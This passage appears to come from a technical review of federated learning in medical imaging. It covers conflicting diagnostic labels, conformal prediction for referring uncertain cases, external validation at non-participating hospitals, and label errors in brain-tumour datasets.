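Retinopathy of prematurity, an abnormal growth of blood vessels in the retinas of premature infants, is a leading cause of childhood blindness. Doctors look for "plus disease", in which the vessels are clearly widened and twisted, and call an intermediate state "preplus". *SmartPlus* proposes a computer-generated severity score. It attributes disagreement among experts to differences in how they read the vessels and to the lack of standard thresholds.

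Members of the committee responsible for the international classification have disagreed too. When they graded the same images, the average weighted kappa between two members was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The average correlation between their gradings was 0.88, which suggests that they mostly agreed on which eyes were worse and disagreed more about where plus disease begins.

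Lu, Hanif and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning for multi-center collaboration in ophthalmology*, trained models on about 5,250 retinal photographs from seven hospitals. Each photograph had two labels, the diagnosis in the infant's chart and a reference diagnosis that combined the chart with the opinions of three image graders. According to *Federated Learning in Ocular Imaging*, a review that covers the study, federated training performed comparably to pooled training in most comparisons, with AUCs from 0.93 to 0.96. The federated model did better than the local one at four of the seven hospitals.

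The researchers also checked whether local models performed better at hospitals whose chart diagnoses agreed more closely with the reference. The correlation was 0.39, with a P-value of 0.39, so seven hospitals were too few to tell. Performance was much more clearly related to training set size, with a correlation of 0.92.

A companion study by the same group used federated learning to compare how the hospitals diagnosed infants. The researchers trained a model on chart diagnoses alone and combined its probabilities for no plus, preplus and plus into one severity score. The share of infants diagnosed with preplus and the severity of eyes that doctors had labelled "no plus" both varied significantly between hospitals. An eye that one hospital considered normal could therefore resemble one that another considered abnormal.

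Part of the variation probably reflects real differences between patients. Hospitals whose infants were born earlier had higher average severity, and gestational age accounted for about half of the variation between hospitals. If a hospital has sicker infants, the eyes in its "no plus" group will also be more severe on average, even if it uses the same threshold as other hospitals. A more direct test would compare how often each hospital diagnoses plus disease in eyes with the same score.

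The score usefully puts all the eyes on one scale, but the federated model learned that scale from the same conflicting diagnoses, and the scale doesn't determine where treatment should start. *Federated Learning in Ocular Imaging* therefore goes too far in concluding that the model could standardise diagnoses without a consensus of experts. Both studies also simulated the federation. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, still describes federated work on this disease as limited.

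### What a model learns from conflicting labels

Suppose all doctors would place an eye at the same point s on a severity scale from 1 to 9, but hospital A diagnoses plus disease from 5 upwards and hospital B from 7 upwards. Each trains a simple model of its own diagnoses:

A: log-odds of plus = 4(s − 5)

B: log-odds of plus = 4(s − 7).

With equal weights, FedAvg produces 4(s − 6), which puts the line at 6, where neither hospital draws it. The shared model misses an eye at 5.5 that A's doctors would treat as plus disease, and it flags one at 6.5 that B's doctors would not. If A had three quarters of the weight, the line would move to 5.5, so the cutoff for diagnosis would depend on the hospitals' relative sizes.

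Pooled training has the same problem. For eyes between 5 and 7, a flexible model learns the share labeled "plus", which is A's share of those eyes. If A supplied 60% of them, the model predicts a 60% probability for every eye in that range. This looks like uncertainty about the eye, although the doctors at each hospital may have no doubt. With a 50% threshold, the model applies A's cutoff to patients at every hospital.

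More data only makes the 60% a more precise estimate of the share of eyes in the disputed range that came from hospital A. The standard error is 4.9 percentage points with 100 such eyes and 0.5 with 10,000.

Adding a local constant to the shared log-odds would restore each hospital's own cutoff. Adding 4 gives A's model, and subtracting 4 gives B's. But here the constant would reproduce each hospital's labeling habits, including mistaken ones. Label counts alone don't show whether hospitals define the diagnosis differently, so a hospital should compare labels on shared cases before fitting a constant. A constant is also not enough if the doctors rank the eyes differently, for example because some give more weight to twisting and others to widening.

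### Lymph nodes in pancreatic cancer

Poor results on hard cases can have causes other than a badly placed diagnostic cutoff. *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* tried to predict from CT scans whether pancreatic cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in 546 patients in Bonn, Berlin and Göttingen. The labels came from tissue examined after surgery, a tumour board's consensus, or both, so doctors' habits in reading images should matter less than they do for plus disease.

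In Berlin, FedAvg had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.00, while FedBN had 0.05 and 0.90. The reported ratios fit a test set of 32 patients, 22 with metastases and 10 without, so the counts can be recovered.

| Model | Metastases found, of 22 | Patients correctly cleared, of 10 | Balanced accuracy | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-site | 17 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
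| FedAvg | 21 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| FedBN | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| The study's own federated method | 14 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Pooled | 20 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The FedAvg model classified 31 of the 32 patients as positive, and the FedBN model classified two as positive. This difference is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test patients, so the two methods produced models that behave differently. Neither model was useful, since classifying every patient as positive gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

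The table does not show that pooled training was better than FedAvg. The pooled model found one fewer metastasis and correctly cleared two more patients. Its specificity was 2 out of 10 (95% confidence interval 3% to 56%), compared with 0 out of 10 for FedAvg (0% to 31%). A logistic regression on features from the pretrained network scored 0.56, slightly above the fully trained pooled model, but that difference is just as uncertain.

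A different threshold would probably not have fixed the federated models' poor results in Berlin. The area under the precision–recall curve summarises precision across all thresholds, and ranking patients at random would score about 0.69 there, the share of positive patients. FedAvg and FedBN both scored below that. Differences in metastasis rates cannot explain the failures either, because the rates ranged only from 64% in Göttingen to 71% in Bonn. With rates this high, a model that had learned only how common metastases were should lean towards calling patients positive. FedBN leaned towards calling them negative at all three hospitals, which suggests a fault in training or normalisation more than a misplaced threshold.

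The scans may also contain too little information. Standard CT criteria find only 14% to 44% of these metastases, according to earlier work cited in the study. The ratios are consistent with 108 test patients across all three hospitals, although the paper gives the combined test set as 546. On those 108 patients, the model trained on pooled data had a balanced accuracy of 0.60, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.69.

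The study's own method gives less weight to hospitals whose label mix is uneven or whose final layer differs from the shared one. It scored 0.59 overall, with an interval from about 0.49 to 0.69. The paper reports better discrimination in all cohorts, but in Berlin the method did worse than FedAvg. The study is good evidence that averaging can fail badly on a hard task with a few hundred patients, but much weaker evidence about which method to use instead.

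### Agreeing on a label, or recording the disagreement

When the doctors' labels are the problem, hospitals can adjudicate cases together. Readers from several hospitals grade the same images without seeing the original diagnosis, discuss the ones they disagree on, and write down a rule. They don't need to regrade every image. In the example with lines at 5 and 7, the hospitals disagree only about eyes between those values, which they can find using a shared severity score. The readers should also check a random sample, because the score may be wrong about some eyes it places far from either line.

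The results from Lu, Hanif and colleagues are weak evidence that reference diagnoses help. A federated model trained on chart diagnoses differed significantly from a pooled model trained on reference diagnoses (P = 0.017). A federated model trained on reference diagnoses did not differ significantly from a pooled model trained on chart diagnoses (P = 0.22). This would fit a small benefit from the reference labels, but P-values do not measure its size.

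Adjudication gives hospitals a common diagnostic threshold, but that threshold may not be the right one. Later outcomes, such as loss of sight, could help test it, though a treated infant may have kept its sight because of the treatment.

A shared score can also help doctors directly. In *Use of an artificial intelligence generated vascular severity score*, Rodriguez, Rishi and colleagues gave eleven experts such a score with images from 150 eye examinations to see whether their diagnoses of plus disease would become more consistent.

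The alternative is to keep every reader's opinion and train on all of them. If two of three readers diagnose plus disease, the training target is t = 2/3 instead of 1, and the loss for a predicted probability p becomes

−t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p).

This is smallest at p = t, so the model learns what share of readers would make the diagnosis. Readers from all the hospitals grade the same image, and the federation decides how much each opinion counts. When the hospitals' existing labels were pooled, the 60% instead reflected how many eyes hospital A had contributed. A hospital can use the predicted share to choose when to act, for example when half the readers would diagnose plus disease, or when a third would. Each image needs several readings, and three readers give only a rough idea of the share for any one eye, so the model has to average over many similar eyes to estimate it better.

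### Referring uncertain cases to a doctor

The simplest way for a model to abstain on a case is to refer the patient to a doctor when the predicted risk falls in a middle band, such as 30% to 70%. The hospital has to calibrate the risks first. In the threshold example, the uncorrected model gave both patients a risk of 48.5%, near the centre of the band, although one patient's true risk was 30.5%, close to the lower edge.

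Conformal prediction sets the band from data. It returns a set of possible diagnoses that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual version has four steps.

1. The hospital sets aside n patients with known diagnoses whom the model has not trained on.
2. For each of them it calculates a score, 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
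3. It sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the limit q. Here α is the accepted error rate. With 99 patients and α = 0.1, q is the 90th score.
4. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis y for which 1 − p(y) is no greater than q.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces large prediction sets. If the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that their order carries no information, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

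For a yes-or-no question, the set can contain one answer, both or neither, as *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) describes for predicting death. If q is 0.6, a patient with a 55% risk gets both answers and one with a 70% risk gets only "yes". With a more accurate model, q might be 0.3, and the patient at 55% would get neither. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, an empty set or a set with several answers is a reason to send the case to a pathologist.

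Lu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the potential benefit of such referral on photographs of 114 skin conditions. They kept only the cases with the smallest prediction sets.

| Share of cases the model answers | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|
| 100% | 53% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 30% | 90% |
| 20% | 95% |

To reach 90% accuracy on the patients it does not refer, the model has to refer 700 of every 1,000, and it gets about 30 of the other 300 wrong. The conformal guarantee does not cover this use, because it holds on average across all patients and not for those with small prediction sets.

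Small sets can also be hard to interpret. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels that several experts had given to the same image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones, so a set with two diagnoses does not prove that experts would disagree about the patient.

### Why 90% coverage may not hold at every hospital

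When hospitals differ, a new patient is not exchangeable with the pooled calibration patients. If one hospital's scans are harder for the model, scores there tend to be higher, and the correct diagnosis is more often missing from the prediction set. Overall coverage can still be 90% when it is 95% for four fifths of the patients and 70% for the rest.

Lu, Yu and colleagues replace exchangeability with a weaker assumption. A new patient comes from hospital k with a known probability, proportional to nₖ + 1, and is exchangeable only with that hospital's calibration patients. With K hospitals and N calibration patients in total, q becomes the score in position (1 − α)(N + K), rounded up. Coverage is then at least 1 − α and, if the method allows empty sets and no scores are tied, at most

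1 − α + K/(N + K).

With 20 hospitals and 100 calibration patients at each, the cutoff for 90% coverage is the 1,818th smallest of the 2,000 scores, and actual coverage is between 90% and 91%. With only five patients at each, the cutoff would be the 108th of 100 scores, which doesn't exist, so every prediction set would have to list every diagnosis. To avoid this, the hospitals need an average of at least nine calibration patients each. They can send the server compressed summaries of their scores instead of the scores themselves.

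This guarantee is still an average over the federation, so it can hide failures at individual hospitals. *When Average Calibration Fails* (2026) applies a related method, which limits the share of the tumour that a predicted outline misses, to 1,251 brain-tumour scans from 20 institutions. The method looked well calibrated on average, but eight institutions failed the target, and at the worst one the model missed 17.8% of the tumour. Chance may account for some of the failures at institutions with few scans. Weighting by patients and weighting by institutions also led to different limits, so a federation has to decide whether it is promising reliability to the average patient or to the average hospital.

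Coverage can fail for one diagnosis in the same way. If 10% of patients die, overall coverage can be 90% with 98% coverage among survivors but only 18% among those who die. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* reports coverage below the target on two outside datasets. On one of them, the failures were concentrated in severe disease, where a missed diagnosis matters most. Allowing only neighbouring grades in a set improved coverage of severe cases but made the sets larger.

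One remedy is to calibrate for each group, either separately or jointly. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) tested a joint method on images of nine tissue types divided among five simulated sites. The ordinary federated method had 90.5% coverage overall but 88.3% in its worst group. With moderately compressed summaries, the new method had between 89.8% and 91.3% coverage in every group, and the prediction sets grew only slightly. With heavily compressed summaries, coverage in one group fell to 85.3%. The groups were predicted tissue types, not hospitals, and the method protects only groups defined in advance.

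If the hospitals differ only in how common each diagnosis is, they can reweight the calibration patients, as Plassier, Makni and colleagues (2023) do in *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift*. To use patients from the hospital where 46% are positive for the one where 18% are, they would count each positive patient 0.18/0.46 = 0.39 times and each negative one 0.82/0.54 = 1.52 times. This is the conformal counterpart of adjusting the intercept, and it also assumes that the findings are equally informative at both hospitals. Correcting for differences in the inputs can fall short. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, coverage across patient groups stayed near 85% with such a correction, against a target of 95%.

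Calibrating on a hospital's own labelled patients is more dependable. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that local calibration with 1,000 images gave 90.2% coverage on blood cells from another source, against a target of 90%. Coverage varies more when the calibration sample is smaller. With 50 patients and the same target, a hospital's true coverage will usually be between 81% and 97%.

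Local calibration can also show that a model is of little use at a hospital. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* tested several networks on retinal scans from other datasets. On one dataset, a network's coverage rose from 75% with the original limits to 95% after calibration on a tenth of the new scans. But the share of scans with a single answer fell from 95% to 21%, so doctors would have to read the other 79%.

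Without local calibration, a model can refer more cases and still be less accurate on the ones it answers. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, a model answered 32% of cases from its original source, referring the rest, and was right on 98% of those it answered. On images from another source, it answered 11.5% and was right on 93% of them.

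All these coverage figures measure agreement with the labels. If hospital A calibrates on its own diagnoses, its prediction sets will cover A's idea of plus disease, and hospital B's will cover B's. Referral has the same limitation, since a doctor at A who rereads an eye at 5.5 will again give A's diagnosis. For cases in the disputed range, the second reader should come from another hospital or from the group that adjudicated the labels.

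## Testing the model at hospitals that did not take part

A hospital that adopts a federated model it did not help train needs to know how well the model works on its own patients. Scores from the participating hospitals are a poor guide because training fitted the model to their scanners, patients and labels. The outside hospital may differ in all three and may have too few labelled cases to recalibrate the model.

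### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients at participating sites | The model works on new patients at the hospitals that trained it | Performance at any other hospital |
| One site left out of training | The training procedure can produce a model that works at a similar hospital | Whether the final model, trained at every site, works elsewhere |
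| External hospitals | The finished model works on existing records from new hospitals | Late or missing data in daily use, and the effect on care |
| Prospective use | The model works on patients as they arrive | Whether it still works after the hospital changes |

Testing on held-out patients is stricter if they are the most recent ones. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* trained on the earliest 63% of operations, tuned on the next 7% and tested on the last 30%. A random split would have mixed old and new patients and hidden any effect of changes in clinical practice.

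Leaving out each site in turn requires a full training run per site, and none of these models is the one the federation will release. The results can underestimate how well the final model will perform at a new hospital, because each model is trained on less data than the final one. They can also overestimate it, because the left-out hospital has usually prepared its data by the same rules as the others.

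External tests are still uncommon. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found them in only 18.8% of studies, and performance was typically lower on outside data. The drop can be large enough to matter clinically. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* reports that an earlier model for collagen VI images developed at one institution reached only 74% accuracy on images from another.

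### Leaving out one X-ray collection at a time

Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*, used about 612,000 chest X-rays from five collections. They trained a model with FedAvg on a simulated federation of four collections, with 15,000 training images from each, and tested it on the fifth. For comparison, they trained models on the same number of images, 60,000, from a single collection. The table gives the AUC of their convolutional network, averaged over six findings and "no abnormality". It omits the model trained on the Vietnamese collection alone, which had only 15,000 training images.

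| Collection left out | Weakest single-collection model | Best single-collection model | Federated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, Vietnam | 0.846 | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| ChestX-ray14, US | 0.707 | 0.740 | 0.739 |
| CheXpert, US | 0.730 | 0.765 | 0.745 |
| MIMIC-CXR, US | 0.745 | 0.769 | 0.766 |
| PadChest, Spain | 0.804 | 0.824 | 0.828 |

The federated model was about as good as the best single-collection model in four of the five tests. The best collection to train on changed from test to test, and a hospital would not know in advance which one suited it. Training on several collections removes most of the risk of choosing badly, even if it adds little to the best score.

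The exception was CheXpert, where a model trained only on MIMIC-CXR beat the federated one by 0.020. The same software had extracted both datasets' labels from radiologists' reports, which the researchers suggest may explain the result. If so, a model can appear to perform well at a new hospital partly because it matches how that hospital's images were labelled.

When the researchers used all the training images, the federated model beat every single-collection model on every left-out collection. It had trained on more images and more varied ones, so this result doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. Hospitals that contribute the most images may benefit least from federated training. On test patients from MIMIC-CXR, the largest collection, the AUC was 0.828 with local training and 0.827 with federated training. On those from VinDr-CXR, the smallest, it rose from 0.887 to 0.944.

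### The 71-site glioblastoma study

The best-known external test of a real medical federation is *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022). "Boundary" here means a tumour's outline. The study covered 6,314 patients with glioblastoma at 71 sites on six continents. Its model marks three overlapping regions: the enhancing tumour, which lights up with contrast dye; the tumour core, which surgeons aim to remove; and the whole tumour, which includes the surrounding swelling.

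Training started from a public model based on 231 cases from 16 sites. Another 49 sites then joined for 73 rounds of FedAvg, with one local epoch per round, and the researchers saw no meaningful change after round 42. Six more sites with 590 cases took no part in training. The reported total of 6,314 patients includes these 590, and the training sites also set aside a fifth of their cases for validation, so the final model was trained on about 4,600 cases.

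| Region | Starting model's Dice score, participating sites | Gain at participating sites | Gain at held-out sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

(The abstract gives 23% for the whole tumour. The table follows the results section.)

If these are relative gains, the final Dice scores at the participating sites were about 0.80, 0.82 and 0.87. The smaller gains at the held-out sites do not necessarily mean that the final model did worse there, because the starting model may have scored higher at those sites.

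All the gains are relative to the starting model, which had trained on 185 scans, not counting validation cases. That is about 4% of the number the final model used. The study is good evidence that more data from more hospitals helps, including at hospitals outside the federation. It cannot show that federated training matches pooled training, because nobody trained a pooled model on the same patients.

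Two further comparisons make the value of the full federation less clear. A preliminary model trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites was already much better than the starting model. The full federation more than doubled the data but did not significantly improve results on the centrally collected held-out cases. The four largest sites had also each continued training the public model on their own patients. Averaging the outputs of those four models, which were trained on about a third of the federation's data, gave results not significantly different from the federated model's (P = 0.1). In *Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT*, by contrast, the federated model generalised better than both the single-site models and their ensemble. An ensemble of single-site models needs no rounds of training between hospitals, so it is a useful baseline for any external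 test.

The held-out group has limitations too. Of its 590 cases, 362 came from one of the six "sites", which was the archive of a clinical trial. The archive drew on many hospitals, which adds variety, but trial patients and their scans may differ from those in ordinary care. The researchers also used some of the held-out cases to compare ten candidates for the final model, so those cases are not a fully independent test of the model they chose. The effect was probably small, because the candidates differed little.

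The reference outlines also affect the scores. The sites prepared their scans with common software, which proposed outlines from existing models for experts to correct. The model could score lower at a new hospital that prepares scans and draws tumours in its own way.

### Forty-one models at 32 institutions

The second part of the FeTS challenge tested finished models. Zenk and colleagues sent 41 brain-tumour models to 32 institutions on six continents, which together had 2,625 test cases. Twenty-four of the institutions had supplied no training cases.

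The top-ranked model usually performed well, with a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions. Two experts' outlines of the same tumour agree at about 0.83. However, at many of the institutions, experts had drawn the reference outlines by correcting those of similar models, which probably raised the model's scores. The comparison therefore does not prove that the model outperforms experts.

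Models scored clearly lower at several institutions, mostly on the enhancing tumour and the tumour core. The best models had similar scores at any given institution, but their scores varied considerably between institutions. Choosing the winner over the runner-up would have made little difference to a hospital where all the leading models did badly. The only model designed to adapt to new data, by recalculating its batch-normalisation statistics during testing, came ninth.

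Models failed on individual cases both at institutions that had supplied training cases and at those that had not. The researchers found recurring errors in some of the worst outlines. The top model marked changes caused by another disease as swelling around the tumour and missed a small enhancing spot separate from the main tumour. Models also marked seemingly random areas as dead tissue when the core was unclear. Some of these are the rare and borderline cases that an average score hides, since missing one small spot barely changes the overlap for a large tumour.

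All 41 models were trained on pooled data, so federated training cannot have caused these failures. When a federated model fails at an external hospital, the federation should, if possible, test a pooled model there too before blaming client drift or the averaging method.

### A method that failed only on new data

A model that performs well at participating sites can fail completely elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues tested seven of the shared-model methods in their benchmark on five datasets from outside the federation. The table gives Dice scores as percentages for FedAvg and for FedLWS, the layer-by-layer averaging method.

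| Outside dataset | FedAvg, participating sites | FedAvg, outside | FedLWS, participating sites | FedLWS, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal vessels, ARIA | 73.0 | 63.4 | 75.3 | 66.4 |
| Retinal vessels, IOSTAR | 73.0 | 64.0 | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| Prostate, MSD | 84.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Bowel polyps, Kvasir-SEG | 74.4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 20.7 |
| Breast tumours, BUS | 80.6 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 74.2 |

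FedAvg lost between two and ten points on the outside datasets. FedLWS had the best score of all seven methods on three of them but did very badly on the polyp images. Its polyp score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 9.7, so no run can have scored much above 34, and the low average was not caused by a single bad run.

The results of Zhu and colleagues only loosely support their conclusion that a method's performance on new data is closely tied to its performance at the participating sites. At the participating polyp sites, FedLWS scored less than one point below FedAvg, but on the outside dataset the gap was 51 points. On breast ultrasound, FedLWS was the weakest of the seven methods at the participating sites but about as good as the others on outside data. A federation therefore needs to test its chosen method on outside data, even if that method did well in someone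 else's benchmark or on another organ.

### How much one external hospital can show

Suppose a model detects 36 of 40 cases at an external hospital, a sensitivity of 90%. For a proportion p measured on n cases, a common 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If the model detects 36 of 40 patients with the condition at one hospital (p = 0.9, n = 40), the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity is (0.948 ± 0.105)/1.096, or about 77% to 96%. The model could therefore be missing anywhere from one patient in 25 to almost one in four. If it detects 32 of 40 at a second hospital, the interval is 65% to 90%. The difference of 10 percentage points between the hospitals has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance alone could explain it.

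A test at an outside hospital can include very few patients with the outcome being predicted. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury*, simulated a federation of four Chinese hospitals with 6,863 older surgical patients and tested the resulting models on 353 patients from a fifth. Only 20 of the 353 had delirium and 22 had kidney injury.

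| Outcome | Federated AUC, participating hospitals | Federated AUC, fifth hospital (95% interval) | Pooled AUC, fifth hospital (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium | 0.725 | 0.701 (0.580 to 0.813) | 0.706 (0.599 to 0.817) |
| Kidney injury | 0.780 | 0.741 (0.636 to 0.835) | 0.733 (0.646 to 0.815) |

The federated model detected 15 of the 20 delirium cases (75% sensitivity), and the pooled model detected 13 (65%). The researchers call federated and pooled training comparable because the differences were not significant, but with only 20 cases, the study could have missed even a substantial difference.

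The models were miscalibrated at the fifth hospital. They overestimated the risk of delirium there, where 5.7% of patients had it, compared with 13.8% at the other hospitals. If the hospitals differed only in how common delirium was, a predicted risk of 20% should have been about 9%. Training on pooled data also led to overestimates, so a better method of averaging the hospitals' models would not have fixed the problem.

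Other evidence is mixed on whether averaging makes a model better or worse than pooled training at new hospitals. In *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, two federated models did better than a pooled one at external health facilities. The researchers hypothesise that averaging acts as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training sites too closely. At the outside clinics in the FL-Net study, pooled training did slightly better, though neither kind of model was useful there.

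A model should be tested at several external hospitals, even when one of them supplies a large dataset. *MORPHFED* (2026), a study of blood-cell images, trains at two centres and holds out 12,992 images from a hospital in Barcelona. That many images can give a precise measure of overall accuracy in Barcelona, but data from one hospital can't show how accuracy varies from one new hospital to the next.

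Suppose a model's true sensitivity averages 90% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of τ = 5 percentage points between them. If researchers test N cases spread evenly over H hospitals, the standard error of the estimated average is about

√(τ²/H + 0.9 × 0.1/N).

Testing the model on 4,000 cases at one hospital estimates its average performance across hospitals with a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. Testing it on 40 cases at each of ten hospitals lowers the standard error to 2.2 points with a tenth as many cases. A hospital that wants to predict its own result still faces the full 5-point variation between hospitals.

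### Reporting the worst results beside the average

The spread between hospitals can be as misleading as the average. In the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, Ditto's scores on the heart-chamber task varied less between hospitals than FedAvg's, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points against 3.5. But Ditto also had a lower average (78.8 against 82.4) and a lower score at the worst hospital (74.8 against 79.0). Its scores were more even mainly because it did worse at the hospitals where FedAvg did best.

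The lowest score also needs careful interpretation, because when many hospitals test a model, at least one is likely to get a poor result by chance. If a model's sensitivity were exactly 90% at each of 20 hospitals and each tested 40 cases, there would be a 58% chance that at least one hospital measured 80% or less. The federation should retest the model on new patients at the lowest-scoring hospital before trying to explain the result, and that hospital should use the model cautiously in the meantime.

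A report of an external test should therefore include:

- the average over patients and the average over hospitals;
- the result at every hospital, or at least the worst one and the spread, with the number of cases and a confidence interval for each;
- results for subgroups chosen before the test, such as age groups, scanner types, disease stages and rare diagnoses;
- calibration, and sensitivity and specificity at the threshold that doctors will use;
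- a description of the worst individual failures, from a doctor who has looked at them;
- the number of patients and hospitals that the researchers excluded, with the reasons.

Federated training improved Zhang and colleagues' model for iron deficiency at 24 of 25 blood-donation centres. The AUC ranged from 0.844 to 0.909, and its standard deviation between centres fell from 0.029 to 0.020. All 25 centres took part in the training, so this narrow range may not hold elsewhere.

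### Sending the model to the hospitals

External testing can keep patient data at the hospital, as federated training does. The hospital receives the model, runs it on local patients' data and returns only the scores. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an open platform for this. The organisers define the task, the measures and how to prepare the data. Each hospital prepares its cases accordingly and registers the dataset with a central server without uploading patients' records. It then downloads the model in a software container, which includes everything needed to run it, and calculates the scores locally.

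Testing the model at an outside hospital is less risky for patients than federated training. The hospital shares only a few scores, which carry far less information than millions of parameters, and it can disconnect the computer from the network while the model runs. The risk for the model's owner is greater, because other institutions receive a copy of the model.

The FeTS challenge used MedPerf to run models at its 32 institutions. Setup was a bigger obstacle than computing time. It took several weeks of emails, shared log files and video calls, even though every institution had first tried a reference model on sample cases and some of its own. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per model and patient. Five institutions could run only some of the models, mostly because of incompatible graphics hardware. Early users of MedPerf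 also reported too few error messages and thin documentation, which the developers have since rewritten.

If hospitals return only average scores, nobody outside them can find out why the model failed. Zenk and colleagues had this problem because they knew little about the scanners and patients behind the low scores. Hospitals could instead return a score for each case with a few broad facts, such as scanner type, age group and tumour size, and have a local doctor describe the worst cases.

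Privacy rules limit how precisely hospitals can report their patient numbers. FL-Net, the software described in *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026), lets researchers ask hospitals how many suitable patients they have, but by default it reports any number below 100 as zero. The search would then miss a hospital with 60 cases of a rare tumour, even though that hospital would be very valuable for an external test. Hospitals can change the threshold, so the organisers of a test for a rare disease should ask about it before searching.

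### Prospective use and later changes

All the external tests described so far used existing records. A prospective test fixes the model and its threshold in advance and applies them to patients as they arrive. The safest start is a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions but doctors don't see them. This measures accuracy under real conditions without affecting care. Researchers can learn whether the predictions help patients only if doctors use them, preferably in a trial that randomly assigns patients or wards to care with or without the model.

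Old records can contain information that is not available when doctors need a prediction. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the length of the operation was among the strongest predictors of delirium, but nobody knows it before surgery. The researchers also trained a pooled model on only the information available before the operation. At the fifth hospital, its AUC was 0.584 for delirium and 0.586 for kidney injury, compared with 0.706 and 0.733 for the pooled model with all the variables. Doctors who wanted to plan prevention before surgery would therefore get much weaker predictions than the main results suggest. A prospective test would reveal this because the model would have to make its prediction when the doctors need it.

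A good prospective result can also go out of date. Hospitals replace scanners, merge with others, change their laboratory methods and start treating different patients. A hospital can detect some of these changes without any new diagnoses. Suppose a model normally flags 10% of a hospital's 500 scans a month. The monthly count should be about 50, with a standard deviation of 6.7, and will rarely fall outside 30 to 70. If it jumps to 80 the month after a scanner replacement, the hospital should investigate. An unchanged count is only weakly reassuring, because the model could be missing more cases and raising more false alarms at the same time.

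Measuring a loss of sensitivity requires confirmed diagnoses. A hospital needs about 70 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 1% of scans show the disease, finding that many patients takes about 7,000 scans, or 14 months at 500 scans a month. For rarer diseases, one hospital would take too long to find enough patients, but several hospitals that install the same new scanner could combine their counts of detected and missed cases.

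Before it has enough diagnoses, the hospital can also compare brightness histograms from the old and new scanners and have doctors check the model's results on the first hundred or so new scans. A hospital that uses FedBN also needs to update its normalisation layers, which still hold the old scanner's values. In the earlier example, the second hospital's stored mean was 10 and its standard deviation was 2. If the new scanner gives that signal a mean of 0, a typical scan's value would reach the later layers as (0 − 10)/2 = −5 instead of 0. Remeasuring the mean and variance on new scans corrects this without any labels, but it changes the model, so the hospital should then repeat its accuracy test.

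After retraining, the shared model also needs a new external test, preferably at hospitals that have never been part of the federation. An external hospital that likes the model may well ask to join the next round of training, and once it does, testing there no longer measures how the model performs at hospitals that did not train it. A federation that plans to keep updating its model should therefore agree with a few hospitals that they will test the model but never train it.

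## Handling bad labels and corrupted updates from participating hospitals

Wrong labels are common even in carefully prepared datasets. After the FeTS challenge, 16 institutions shared brain-tumour test cases with the organisers, and one organiser inspected the reference outlines of all 1,201 patients. Zenk and colleagues report major errors in 125 cases (10.4%), with a median of five per institution. Some outlines were empty, very noisy or badly drawn. Other cases were duplicates, or had faults from aligning the scans or removing the skull from the image.

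In a subtler mistake, annotators had labelled blood as enhancing tumour in 43 cases. Blood can look bright on a scan both with and without contrast dye. Another 46 cases may have involved a part of the tumour core that is hard to tell from the surrounding swelling. The organisers treated these as legitimate disagreement between experts rather than errors.

Excluding the 125 cases did not significantly change the challenge results. The researchers suggest this may be because the training data contained the same problems. A model that has learned to mark blood as tumour scores well on a test case whose label contains the same mistake.

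### Using a model to find wrong labels

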